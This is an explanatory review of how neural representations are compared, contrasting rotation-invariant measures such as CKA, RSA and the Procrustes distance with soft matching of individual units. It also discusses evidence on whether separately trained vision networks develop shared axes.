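# Single-Neuron Tuning and Rotation-Invariant Metrics: Do the Axes of a Neural Representation Matter?

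## What do rotation-invariant metrics compare?

A neural representation is the pattern of activity that stimuli evoke in a population of neurons, or in one layer of an artificial neural network. Researchers often compare two representations to learn, for example, whether two separately trained networks have learned the same thing or whether a vision model resembles the visual cortex. Most of the measures they use give the same score even if the space of activity patterns is rotated. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) argued that such measures miss part of a representation because they ignore which neuron responds to what. On the opposing view, which they sum up as "geometry is all you need", only the arrangement of the population's responses matters, and the individual neurons are one arbitrary coordinate system among infinitely many.

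Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether the axes matter, because some brain cells respond very selectively (to edges at one angle, or to one particular person) while others respond to several features of a task at once. The answer also affects which tools are legitimate in AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. If the axes are arbitrary, reading information off single neurons recovers nothing that reading along a random direction would not, as de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*.

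### The response matrix

Suppose an experimenter shows M stimuli to a system with N units and records every response. A unit here is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector or, in a brain, one recorded cell. The responses form a matrix X, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit.

A column of X is one unit's tuning curve, the list of its responses to all the stimuli. The term comes from neurophysiology, where the classic example is Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats. They found neurons that respond most to an edge at a preferred orientation and less as the edge turns away from it, so plotting response against angle gives a bell-shaped curve. A unit's responses to a thousand unrelated photographs are also a tuning curve, even though the photographs don't lie on a scale like angle.

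Each row of X is the population response to one stimulus. Its N numbers are the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has one axis per unit, so the whole matrix is a cloud of M points. The distances and angles between those points make up the representational geometry. The closer two points are, the more similar the population's responses to those stimuli, and the easier the stimuli are to confuse.

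The rows and columns of X hold the same numbers, so information is lost only when networks are compared. Two networks often have different numbers of units, and even when the numbers match, the seventeenth unit of one has no reason to correspond to the seventeenth of the other. Any sensible measure therefore has to ignore the order of the columns. How much else it should ignore is less obvious. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual candidates: reorderings of the units, orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections), uniform rescaling, shifts of the whole cloud, and invertible linear maps, which can also stretch and shear the cloud. Reorderings are a special case of orthogonal transformations, which are themselves a special case of invertible linear maps.

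A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to either representation doesn't change the score. Klabunde and colleagues argue that a measure should be invariant to exactly those transformations under which one considers two representations equivalent. Choosing a measure therefore commits a researcher to a view of what counts as the same representation, even if they haven't considered the question.

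### Five common measures

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, observe that neuroscientists increasingly use methods that analyse population geometry and ignore single-neuron tuning. Five measures account for most of this work. Each compares the response matrices X and Y of two systems shown the same stimuli.

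Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, computes how dissimilar the population responses are for every pair of stimuli within each system, then correlates the two resulting lists of dissimilarities. With Euclidean distance as the dissimilarity, rotations and shifts don't change the result, and the final correlation removes overall scale. The original version instead used the Pearson correlation between population responses. It is not strictly rotation-invariant, because a correlation first subtracts each response's average over the units, and a rotation changes that average. Khosla and Williams list RSA among the rotation-invariant measures without this qualification, but the overview by Klabunde and colleagues includes the qualification.

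Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the proposal of Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. One subtracts the mean from each column and forms XXᵀ, the M-by-M table of dot products between population responses, and likewise YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, with each treated as one long vector:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

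where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation, uniform rescaling and, thanks to the centring, shifts.

The matrix YᵀX in the numerator contains the dot product of every tuning curve in one system with every tuning curve in the other. CKA therefore depends on tuning curves, but only through a sum of squares over all pairs. Suppose all tuning curves have length one, and those of the second network are at right angles to each other. A unit in the first network that matches a single unit in the second adds 1 to the sum. A unit that is an equal blend of four units in the second has a dot product of 0.5 with each and adds 4 × 0.25 = 1, so an exact match between two units contributes no more than a blend.

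The Procrustes distance is the most literal of the five. After centring both clouds and scaling them to the same total size, one rotates and reflects Y until it lies as close as possible to X, and measures what distance remains:

d(X, Y) = min over orthogonal Q of ‖X − YQ‖.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) places the Procrustes distance within the statistical theory of shape, in which an object's shape is what remains after rotations are removed. This distance ignores only shifts, uniform rescaling and orthogonal transformations.

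Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is much more permissive. It finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average correlation or the average squared correlation. Any invertible linear map of the units leaves the set of available weighted sums unchanged, so it doesn't affect the score.

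Linear regression predicts each unit of X from a weighted sum of the units of Y, and the score is the share of X's total variance that the predictions capture. The score is asymmetric. Applying any invertible linear map to Y leaves it unchanged, because the fitted weights absorb the map. Rotating X also leaves it unchanged, because rotation moves variance between units without changing the total. Uniformly rescaling X has no effect either, but stretching X more in some directions than others can change the score.

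Kornblith and colleagues had a practical reason for choosing a measure that ignores rotations but not all invertible linear maps. They proved that a measure that ignores all such maps gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many units as there are stimuli, which is common in wide networks. As a sanity check, they also trained ten image classifiers of identical architecture from different random starting weights and tested how often each measure rated the architecturally corresponding layer in another network as the most similar. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and CCA 1.4% or 10.6%, depending on how the correlations are averaged. This is good evidence that CCA ignores too much in this setting, but no evidence that CKA ignores the right amount, because the comparison included no measure that matches units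 one by one.

### Why rotation drops out

The algebra is short. Multiplying X on the right by an orthogonal matrix Q rotates the cloud, and an orthogonal matrix satisfies QQᵀ = I. Therefore

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

Rotating a representation does not change the table of dot products between its responses to the stimuli. Distances are also unchanged, because the squared distance between two responses is the sum of each response's dot product with itself, minus twice their dot product with each other. Any measure computed from XXᵀ and YYᵀ alone is therefore rotation-invariant.

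This holds for all five metrics, with RSA in its Euclidean form. For RSA and CKA, it follows directly from the definitions. The Procrustes distance is equivalent to the Bures distance between the two dot-product tables. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) uses this equivalence to connect the Procrustes distance with decoding. CCA and regression also need the set of all weighted sums of a system's units, which XXᵀ determines too.

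A small change to a rotation-invariant metric can break the invariance. Projection-weighted CCA, for example, averages the canonical correlations, weighting each by the sum of the absolute overlaps between its canonical variable and the individual tuning curves. Rotating the axes changes this sum, though it would leave a sum of squares unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the overlaps in the weights and the correlations turns the formula into linear regression.

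For example, suppose we measure two units' responses to four stimuli: a horizontal bar (A), a vertical bar (B), a blank screen (C) and both bars together (D). The table gives these responses in the original axes and after a 45-degree rotation.

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, rotated | Unit 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: horizontal bar | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B: vertical bar | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
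| C: blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: both bars | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

The four points are the corners of a square. A and B lie 1.41 apart, as do C and D, and the other four pairs lie 1 apart. All six distances are the same in the rotated columns, because a tilted square is still the same square. CKA, CCA and regression therefore give the two codes their maximum score, as does Euclidean RSA, and the Procrustes distance between them is zero. (The original correlation-based RSA does change. Across the two units A and B correlate at −1 before the rotation, and afterwards A's two responses are equal, so the correlation has no defined value.)

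The tuning curves, however, have nothing obvious in common. In the original axes, unit 1 detects horizontal bars and unit 2 detects vertical ones. After the rotation, the first unit signals the difference between horizontal and vertical, which is zero for both a blank screen and a full one, and the second signals the total number of bars. Firing rates cannot be negative, so a brain that used the rotated code would need to add a constant to the first unit's response, but this shift would not change the distances either.

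### Tuning determines geometry, but not the reverse

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that the full set of tuning curves determines every population response, and hence every distance between responses, but the distances don't determine the tuning curves. Any rotation of the cloud of responses preserves the distances while replacing each tuning curve with a linear combination of the old ones. They illustrate this with a population of bell-shaped tuning curves for the orientation of an edge. Shifting and rotating the population's responses produces tuning curves of a qualitatively different form with an identical distance matrix.

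On their account, geometry does not show how the information about a given distinction is spread over the units. A handful of selective cells might carry it, or every cell might carry a little. Geometry does determine how well a linear readout or an ideal observer can in principle decode any distinction among the stimuli, provided the noise in the responses is equally large in all directions and does not depend on the stimulus. If the noise is correlated or uneven, one has to transform the activation space to even it out before measuring distances.

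There is a reasonable case for ignoring rotations beyond convenience. A rotation preserves the information in a representation, and a following layer with adjustable weights could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues add that a metric invariant to rotation is automatically invariant to reordering the neurons, which everyone needs. But it is also invariant to all other rotations, and Khosla and Williams's soft matching distance is an attempt to keep only the invariance to reordering. Klabunde and colleagues mention a case where the extra invariance is plainly unwanted. In some word embeddings (vectors that stand for words), someone has deliberately made each axis a scale between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", and after a rotation the axes would no longer match those scales. The dispute is over whether anything similar happens in networks and brains where nobody arranged the axes by hand.

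### Privileged bases, and four claims about axes

A basis is a set of coordinate axes, and a system's native basis is the one its own units provide. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains what might make that basis special. If a model's word embeddings are multiplied by an invertible matrix, and the weights that read them by its inverse, the coordinates change but the outputs do not, so there is no reason to single out the original axes. This is no longer true when the layer is followed by an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately, for example by setting negative values to zero, because rotating before the function gives a different result from rotating after it. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes some directions unlike the others. Their definition concerns only the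 architecture, but training may add to the effect. De Varda and colleagues cite work arguing that an optimiser that operates coordinate by coordinate can further encourage features to line up with the native axes. The special directions also need not be the coordinate axes, and *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) treats the standard axes as one common case of a more general idea.

Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis makes features more likely to align with units but does not guarantee that they will. This caution is easy to forget because "the axes matter" can refer to any of four claims, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

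They may mean that the axes recur, so that separately trained networks, or different individuals' brains, contain units with matching tuning curves, up to reordering. De Varda and colleagues call this axis convergence and note that one can test it without knowing what the units mean. "Convergent basis" is the clearest name for such axes, but the literature often calls them privileged too. For example, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) applies "privileged axes" to units, filters or voxels (small volumes of brain tissue in a scan) whose tuning agrees between brains and networks. An activation function singles out a layer's axes in every network that has one, but this doesn't guarantee that two networks will put the same things on those axes.

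Or they may mean that the axes line up with interpretable features, such as the sentiment of a sentence or whether its subject is singular or plural. Testing this requires an external list of features to compare against, because units could recur from network to network even if each responds to many unrelated things, a property called mixed selectivity in brains and polysemanticity in artificial networks. Such mixed responses don't prove that the axes are unimportant, however. De Varda and colleagues point out that a unit with several roles may still favour particular information more than a random combination of units would.

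A stronger claim is that the network could not work as well in other axes. The conference abstract *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* presents a separate hypothesis that privileged axes improve task performance when something in the architecture, such as a nonlinear activation function, breaks the rotational symmetry. Finding the same units in two networks would not establish this, because both might have got their axes from a shared quirk of training that doesn't improve performance.

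Finally, someone may mean that particular units matter causally, so that silencing one (an ablation) damages a specific ability. Such a result needs a comparison with other directions. In the bars example, silencing unit 1 in the original axes makes the horizontal bar indistinguishable from a blank screen, while silencing the first unit in the rotated axes makes it indistinguishable from the vertical bar. Both ablations do specific damage, so the damage alone cannot show that either pair of axes is special.

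## What do these metrics miss, and how can it be measured?

Khosla and Williams claim that soft matching captures geometric facts about representations that are "entirely missed by rotation-invariant metrics". RSA and CKA also measure only geometry, but this claim concerns the shape of the cloud that tuning curves form as points in a space with one axis per stimulus.

### The cloud of tuning curves

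Call the N tuning curves x₁ to x_N. The table of dot products between population responses is a sum with one term per unit:

XXᵀ = x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + x_Nx_Nᵀ.

The entry for stimuli A and B is the sum, over all units, of each unit's response to A times its response to B. Dividing by N gives the average product, a second moment of the cloud. Together, these second moments give only the cloud's mean squared extent in each direction of stimulus space.

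Rotating a response matrix X leaves XXᵀ unchanged. Conversely, if two response matrices have the same number of units and the same XXᵀ, one is a rotation of the other, so a rotation-invariant metric must treat them as identical even if their tuning curves differ in other ways. For a given number of units, these metrics therefore depend on the cloud of tuning curves only through its second moment, which is XXᵀ divided by the number of units.

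Clouds with the same second moment can differ in many ways. Suppose f is a tuning curve that responds only to faces and h is one that responds only to houses, each of length one. One network has 500 units with curve f and 500 with curve h. Another has 1,000 units spread evenly around the circle of blends cos θ·f + sin θ·h. The first cloud is two tight clusters and the second is a ring, but XXᵀ is 500(ffᵀ + hhᵀ) for both. XXᵀ also doesn't determine whether a cloud has heavy tails (a few units with extreme responses), whether it is skewed, or where its centre, the average tuning curve, lies.

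Rotation-invariant metrics would miss nothing if the tuning curves were independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The second moment determines the whole of such a distribution, and rotating the network just produces another set of draws from it. With enough units, the two sets fill the same region of stimulus space, and every tuning curve has a close partner in the other set. The number of units needed grows quickly with the number of stimuli, because points in a high-dimensional space tend to lie far apart. How much these metrics miss in practice therefore depends on how far the distribution of real tuning curves departs from a zero-mean Gaussian.

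In a network with many units, a random rotation makes the cloud of tuning curves look roughly like a zero-mean Gaussian with the original second moment, whatever shape the cloud had before. This happens because each new tuning curve is a weighted sum of all the old ones, and the random weights behave almost like independent Gaussian draws.

### Matching units one to one

For two networks of equal size, *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* had already proposed a distance that ignores the order of the units but not other rotations. It replaces the orthogonal matrix in the Procrustes distance with a permutation matrix P, which can only reorder columns:

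d(X, Y) = min over permutations P of ‖X − YP‖.

Khosla and Williams call this the one-to-one matching distance. It can be computed without trying every permutation, which would be impractical because even 20 units have more than two quintillion orderings. The squared distance is a sum over pairs of matched units, where each pair contributes ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖², the squared distance between its two tuning curves. Finding the permutation that minimizes this sum is therefore an assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and fast algorithms for such problems have existed for decades.

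To prove that a fast exact solution exists, one relaxes the problem so that each unit can be split among several partners instead of matched to just one. P may then contain any non-negative numbers, as long as every row and column sums to one. The objective is linear in P, so at least one optimum lies at a corner of the set of allowed matrices, and by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the corners are exactly the permutation matrices. Allowing units to split therefore cannot lower the minimum.

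Take the bars example again, in which a 45-degree rotation replaces a horizontal and a vertical detector with a difference signal and a total signal. Khosla and Williams would first centre each column and scale the whole matrix to length one, but raw responses keep the arithmetic easy to follow. The squared distances between tuning curves are:

| | Unit 1, rotated (difference) | Unit 2, rotated (total) |
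|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 (horizontal) | 1.586 | 0.757 |
| Unit 2 (vertical) | 4.414 | 0.757 |

The squared distance is about 2.34 when horizontal is paired with difference and vertical with total, and about 5.17 with the other pairing. The one-to-one distance is the square root of the smaller value, about 1.53, whereas the Procrustes distance is 0.

### Soft matching for networks of different sizes

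Most comparisons involve different numbers of units, where no permutation exists. The relaxed version of the problem still makes sense, though, and soft matching is what one gets by adjusting its constraints. Give each of the Nₓ units in the first network a weight of 1/Nₓ and each of the N_y units in the second a weight of 1/N_y, so that both networks have a total weight of one. A transport plan P specifies how much weight goes from each unit i to each unit j. It has no negative entries, its rows sum to 1/Nₓ and its columns to 1/N_y. The soft matching distance is the cost of the best plan:

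d(X, Y) = √( min over plans P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² ).

Khosla and Williams explain the constraints with a shipping analogy. Each unit in one network is a warehouse that must ship out all its stock, and each unit in the other must receive exactly its quota. The cost of shipping between two units is the squared distance between their tuning curves. When both networks have N units, the soft matching distance equals the one-to-one distance divided by √N, so in the bars example it is 1.53/1.41, or about 1.08.

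This is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two clouds of tuning curves, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. It is therefore symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from X to Y is never more than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. It also depends only on the proportions in which tuning curves occur, so the distance between a network and a copy in which every unit appears twice is zero.

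Many researchers prefer to report a correlation. If every tuning curve is centred and scaled to length one, xᵢᵀyⱼ is the Pearson correlation between two units, and the soft matching score is the largest possible value of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ xᵢᵀyⱼ. For networks of equal size, this is the average correlation between matched units. The plan P that maximises this score also minimises the soft matching distance. This is because ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² equals the squared lengths of the two curves minus twice their dot product, and the constraints on P fix the total contribution of the squared lengths, so only the dot-product term depends on the plan.

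However, published scores are not always comparable. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses the plan to blend units of one network into predictions for each unit of the other, then correlates those predictions with the actual responses. This doesn't change the score when the two networks have the same number of units. When the numbers differ, a blend of several partners usually correlates better with a unit than the partners do on average.

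### Why not pair each unit with its best partner?

A simpler method is to match each unit in one network to its most correlated unit in the other, then average the correlations. Khosla and Williams base this "semi-matching" score on earlier work by Yixuan Li and colleagues, and use three small networks to show how it can mislead. X and Y have three units each, and Z has six. No unit in X resembles any unit in Y, so the score between them is 0. But Z contains a match for every unit in X and every unit in Y, so X and Y each score 1 against Z. Someone who read these scores as similarities would therefore expect X and Y to be alike. A stricter variant that forbids two units from sharing a partner gives the same scores here.

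Soft matching gives 0.5 for X against Z. Each unit in X has a weight of 1/3, but its match in Z can accept only 1/6, so the other half of the weight must go to units that have nothing in common with it. Best-partner matching generally makes wide layers look similar to any other layer, because they offer more candidates for a close match. In the bars example, it also ignores the "difference" unit, because the horizontal and vertical detectors both have the "total" unit as their nearest partner.

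Best-partner matching is still a reasonable way to test whether a large network contains the units of a small one, and for that purpose X and Z should score 1. Khosla and Williams object to using such a one-directional containment score as a measure of overall similarity.

### What rotation does to AlexNet's first layer

Khosla and Williams use the first layer of an actual network as an example: AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. This layer has 64 filters, each an 11-by-11-pixel colour pattern that the network compares with every patch of the image. Many of the trained filters are visibly edge detectors, with light and dark stripes at a particular orientation. When Khosla and Williams apply a random rotation of the 64-dimensional space to the filters and plot the result, few traces of edge detectors remain.

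Rotating the filters is equivalent to rotating the layer's activations before the nonlinearity, so CKA, CCA and the Procrustes distance can't distinguish the two sets, while soft matching can. The example vividly illustrates the information that rotation-invariant metrics miss, but it's limited as evidence. Researchers had known for years that first layers learn edge detectors, and the comparison relies on how the filters look to a person. Because it involves only one network, it shows that AlexNet's own axes are unlike random ones but not whether another network would learn the same axes, especially in deeper layers, where filters are too hard to interpret by eye.

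### The rotation test

Testing for a convergent basis requires two networks and a baseline, which should be the score obtained with other axes for the same network. A soft matching score of, say, 0.4 means little in isolation, because two networks with similar geometry will have somewhat similar tuning curves in almost any axes. A Procrustes alignment is not a sufficient baseline. The Procrustes distance minimises over all rotations and reflections, including permutations, so it can never exceed the one-to-one distance and will usually be smaller even if the native axes are arbitrary.

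To test whether the native axes are arbitrary, Khosla and Williams show the same stimuli to both networks and compute the soft matching score between X and Y in their native axes. They then rotate X by a rotation Q drawn uniformly at random and recompute the best matching and its score. The score should stay about the same if the native axes are arbitrary, and fall if the two networks share axes.

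Khosla and Williams also rotate X by intermediate amounts. Any rotation consists of turns within mutually perpendicular planes, each by its own angle. The fractional rotation Q^α (the matrix exponential of α times the logarithm of Q) multiplies every angle by α, so α = 0 leaves X unchanged and α = 1 gives the complete rotation. In the bars example, the one-to-one distance between the rotated network and the original is 0.78 at α = 0.5 (22.5 degrees) and 1.53 at α = 1 (45 degrees). If the score falls steadily as α increases, they count that as support for a convergent basis. Most of that support comes from the difference in score between α = 0 and α = 1, and the intermediate points mainly confirm that the score declines smoothly as the axes turn away from the native ones.

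A single random rotation could be unusual, so de Varda and colleagues draw ten for each condition, evaluate each at eleven values of α from 0 to 1, and average over the draws. They also test on stimuli that were not used in the matching, a safeguard that Khosla and Williams do not describe for their network comparisons. They use 60% of the stimuli for training, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. When the stimuli are pairs of nearly identical sentences, they keep each pair in the same split, because otherwise the test sentences would be close copies of the training sentences.

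A fall in the score shows that the native axes are better than random ones, but not how good they are. Judging that requires a ceiling, which is the score under the rotation that gives the best match. For networks of equal size, Procrustes alignment finds this rotation, because the best rotation can also do any reordering needed. For networks of unequal size, one can alternate between finding the best transport plan for a fixed rotation and finding the best rotation for a fixed plan, as Shah and Khosla (2025) do in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*. This search can get stuck at a local optimum, so the result may understate the true ceiling.

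The native score then falls on a scale from random axes to the best axes. A score near the top would mean that the units of one network already line up with those of the other about as well as any choice of axes allows. A score just above the bottom would mean that the axes agree better than chance, but most of what the networks share is in directions that no single unit represents. Measuring the ceiling requires held-out stimuli, because a rotation of 1,000 units has almost half a million adjustable parameters and can fit chance patterns in the training responses. A learned rotation that overfits badly could even score below the native axes on new stimuli.

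### What can distort a matching score

Chance matches are the most obvious problem. If a unit responds randomly to 100 stimuli, its best match among 1,000 equally random units will have a correlation of about 0.3. With 1,000 stimuli, the correlation drops to about 0.1. Real responses are usually redundant across stimuli, so the effective number of stimuli is smaller and chance matches are closer. Chance matches also raise the scores of rotated networks, so they inflate the scores themselves more than the gap between native and random axes. Scoring the matches on held-out stimuli removes this inflation.

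De Varda and colleagues argue that matching on signed correlations can put the native axes at a disadvantage when comparing a model with brain scans. Randomly rotated units are as likely to point one way as the other, so they can pair with voxels of either sign, which native units cannot do. When they redid their analysis with signed correlations, their conclusions held, except that the advantage of the native axes in one of the brain datasets became marginal.

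The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose every unit in both networks responds more strongly to high-contrast images, and the networks otherwise have nothing in common. In the native axes, every unit then correlates positively with every unit of the other network. A random rotation gives about half the units in one network the opposite sign, so the score drops sharply even though no unit had a counterpart. The native axes are unusual here because they all point to the same side of the cloud of responses, not because the networks have learned matching units. Using the absolute value of the correlation removes most of this effect.

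Sampling is a bigger problem for brains than for artificial networks, where one can record every unit. If two animals had identical brains and an experimenter recorded a random 1% of the cells in each, only about one recorded cell in a hundred would have its exact counterpart in the other recording. The matching score would be low unless many cells had near-duplicates, so a low score between two brains is weak evidence that their axes differ. Sampling affects measures of geometry much less, because a random sample of units gives an unbiased estimate of the second moment.

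Soft matching also requires every unit to find a partner, even one that is broken or responds to nothing in the stimulus set. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) shows how this can produce the wrong ranking, using a simulated reference population of 100 units and two candidate models. Model A has counterparts for all 100 reference units plus 60 units of pure noise, while model B has 100 units, of which 80 have counterparts in the reference. Soft matching scores A at 0.339 and B at 0.415, so it ranks B above A even though B shares fewer units with the reference.

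To fix this, Kapoor and colleagues transport only a fraction s of the total weight and leave out the worst-matching units. This gives 0.715 for A and 0.645 for B. To choose s, they plot the transport cost against the fraction left out and look for the sharpest bend in the curve. In a simulation with two sets of 120 and 190 units, where 100 units in each set carried signal, this rule discarded the noise units. They warn that when the curve has no clear bend, the rule fails and tends to pick a value at one end of the range.

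A should score better if the extra units are dead recording channels, but a penalty seems fair if they are 60 working units of an artificial network with no equivalent in the brain. Partial matching also violates the triangle inequality. In the example with networks of three, three and six units, setting s to one half lets X match one half of Z perfectly and Y match the other half perfectly, though X and Y have nothing in common. This brings back the behaviour that soft matching was designed to avoid.

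The benefit of partial matching varies widely on brain scans. Kapoor and colleagues pooled the voxels of two visual areas, matched them between two people, and checked how often matched voxels came from the corresponding area. For one pair of areas, this precision rose from 0.881 to 0.971 when the method used 71% of the voxels, but for many other pairs it rose by 0.01 or less. Running the rotation test with partial matching can also show whether any advantage of the native axes persists among the closest matches. The method selects the units again after each rotation, so the selection does not favor the native axes.

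Computation time is a practical limit. The standard algorithm takes time proportional to n³ log n for n units, so doubling the size of both layers makes a comparison a little more than eight times slower. A rotation test with ten rotations and eleven steps needs about a hundred comparisons for every pair of layers.

### Comparing whole networks, and halves of one network

The methods so far compare one layer with one other layer. When networks differ in depth, researchers usually pair each layer with its closest counterpart, which can leave some layers unused and others with several partners. Shah and Khosla's multi-level optimal transport avoids this by adding a second round of transport. It first computes the soft matching cost for every pair of layers, then transports whole layers, so that each layer of one network divides its weight among the layers of the other. This produces one score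 for the whole comparison, which still depends on the axes unless one adds learned rotations.

They test how well the resulting plans predict unit activations on held-out prompts in Llama and Qwen language models. Between Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the average correlation is 0.558, compared with 0.505 when each layer uses only its closest counterpart. A control that shuffles which layers go together, but keeps the best unit matching within each pair, gives 0.510 and beats the closest-counterpart method in four of their six comparisons. Much of the gain over that method may therefore come from blending predictions from several layers, regardless of which layers they are, though the optimised plan beats the shuffled one in all six comparisons.

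Geometric stability, by contrast, requires only one network. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) randomly divides the units of a representation into two halves, computes the distances between stimuli from each half, and correlates the two rankings of distances. The score is the average correlation over 30 random splits, and it is near 1 if both halves yield the same geometry. Renumbering the units does not affect the expected score, but rotating the representation can. When Raju rotates one representation so that its axes follow its directions of greatest variance, stability drops from 0.903 to almost zero, while CKA between the original and rotated versions is 1.000.

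This also shows that representations with identical geometry can differ in ways that matter to an experimenter, particularly one who records only some of the units. But high stability doesn't indicate special axes, because a random rotation of a large network typically mixes a little of every original unit into each new one, so any half of the new units captures nearly the whole representation. A network of highly selective units could score poorly because each half lacks the features that the other half detects. A low score doesn't imply a poor representation either. DINOv2, an image model whose features transfer well to new tasks, is in the bottom quarter of 170 vision models for stability on five of the six datasets Raju examined.

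## Do separately trained vision networks develop the same units?

*Convergent Learning* (2015) was the first systematic attempt to match units across image classifiers, and came well before the rotation test. Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, each from different random starting weights. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, so any differences between their units had almost no effect on overall accuracy.

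A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position in the image. Li and colleagues therefore treated a filter as one unit and recorded its responses over the validation images and positions. They correlated every unit with every unit in the same layer of another network, then paired units both by best partner and by one-to-one assignment. Some first-layer units had nearly perfect counterparts, while others had no partner with a correlation much above 0.3. Deeper layers matched less well:

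| Convolutional layer | Units | Share with no partner correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

For many units, the two pairing methods chose the same partner. Where the choices differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may have different numbers of units for the same feature. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, a one-to-one assignment has to pair the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one.

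Li and colleagues also predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted almost as well as all 256 (an error of 0.39 against 0.37). The first layer needed 4.7 units on average and lost more accuracy (0.24 against 0.17). If one network were a random rotation of the other, each unit would be a blend of nearly all the other network's units, so these small groups are evidence against arbitrary axes in the first two layers. In the three deeper layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty. They could not explain why, and they drew no conclusion about those layers.

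### Native axes against rotated axes

To test deeper layers, Khosla and Williams compared native axes with randomly rotated ones in two convolutional classifiers, ResNet20 and VGG16. They used two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 categories and CIFAR-100 with 100. One test paired two ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. Another paired ResNet20 with VGG16, and a third paired a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100. Each test covered an early and a late layer.

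The soft matching score was highest in the native axes and fell gradually as the rotation increased, in all three tests and at both depths. The agreement therefore does not depend on two networks having the same architecture or the same list of categories. However, the CIFAR comparison tests generality only mildly, because both datasets contain small photographs of everyday objects and animals with similar edges, colours and textures.

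Khosla and Williams plot these scores without giving effect sizes in the text, where they describe the axes as "similar (though obviously not identical)". Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, give numbers for larger networks trained on ImageNet. They ran the rotation test on two copies of each architecture, layer by layer, with one-to-one matching. To keep the computation manageable, they recorded each filter's response only at the centre of the image. The table gives the lowest and highest values across layers:

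| Network | Score, native axes | Score, rotated axes | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% |

The percentages that Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla call drops make sense only relative to the rotated score, because a positive score cannot drop by 202% and stay positive. In the ResNet18 layer with the largest gap, the native score is therefore about three times the rotated one. In one ResNet50 layer, the native axes are barely better than random ones. The lowest native scores, between 0.20 and 0.29, probably belong to deep layers, because scores tend to fall with depth. An average correlation that low means most units in those layers have no close counterpart, as Li and colleagues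 had found in AlexNet.

Networks trained without category labels also develop shared axes. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla repeated the test on two ResNet50 networks trained by a self-supervised method called Momentum Contrast, and rotation lowered the average score by 15%.

Both studies use signed correlations, which can exaggerate the advantage of the native axes. This bias is unlikely to explain a threefold difference on its own, but it could account for some of the smaller gaps.

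### Wider networks, and networks before training

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, reached a much more sceptical conclusion. They began with the finding that averaging the weights of two trained networks produces a network that still works fairly well, provided the units of one are first reordered to match the other's. The loss of accuracy shrinks as the networks get wider, which could mean that wide networks are nearly identical apart from the order of their units.

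Brown and colleagues checked this by directly measuring the average correlation between matched units as they widened ResNet20 in steps, up to 32 times its usual width. The loss from averaging shrank as expected, but the correlation stayed nearly constant. The loss also shrank when they skipped the reordering, and averaging a trained network with a random one did less damage at greater widths. Their explanation is that wide networks tolerate noise better, so a network can still work after being averaged with another whose units are quite different.

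Brown and colleagues then compared trained networks with untrained ones. At all but the narrowest widths, two networks with random weights matched each other better than two trained networks did. They take this as evidence against convergent learning at the level of units, since training seems to make the units of two networks less alike.

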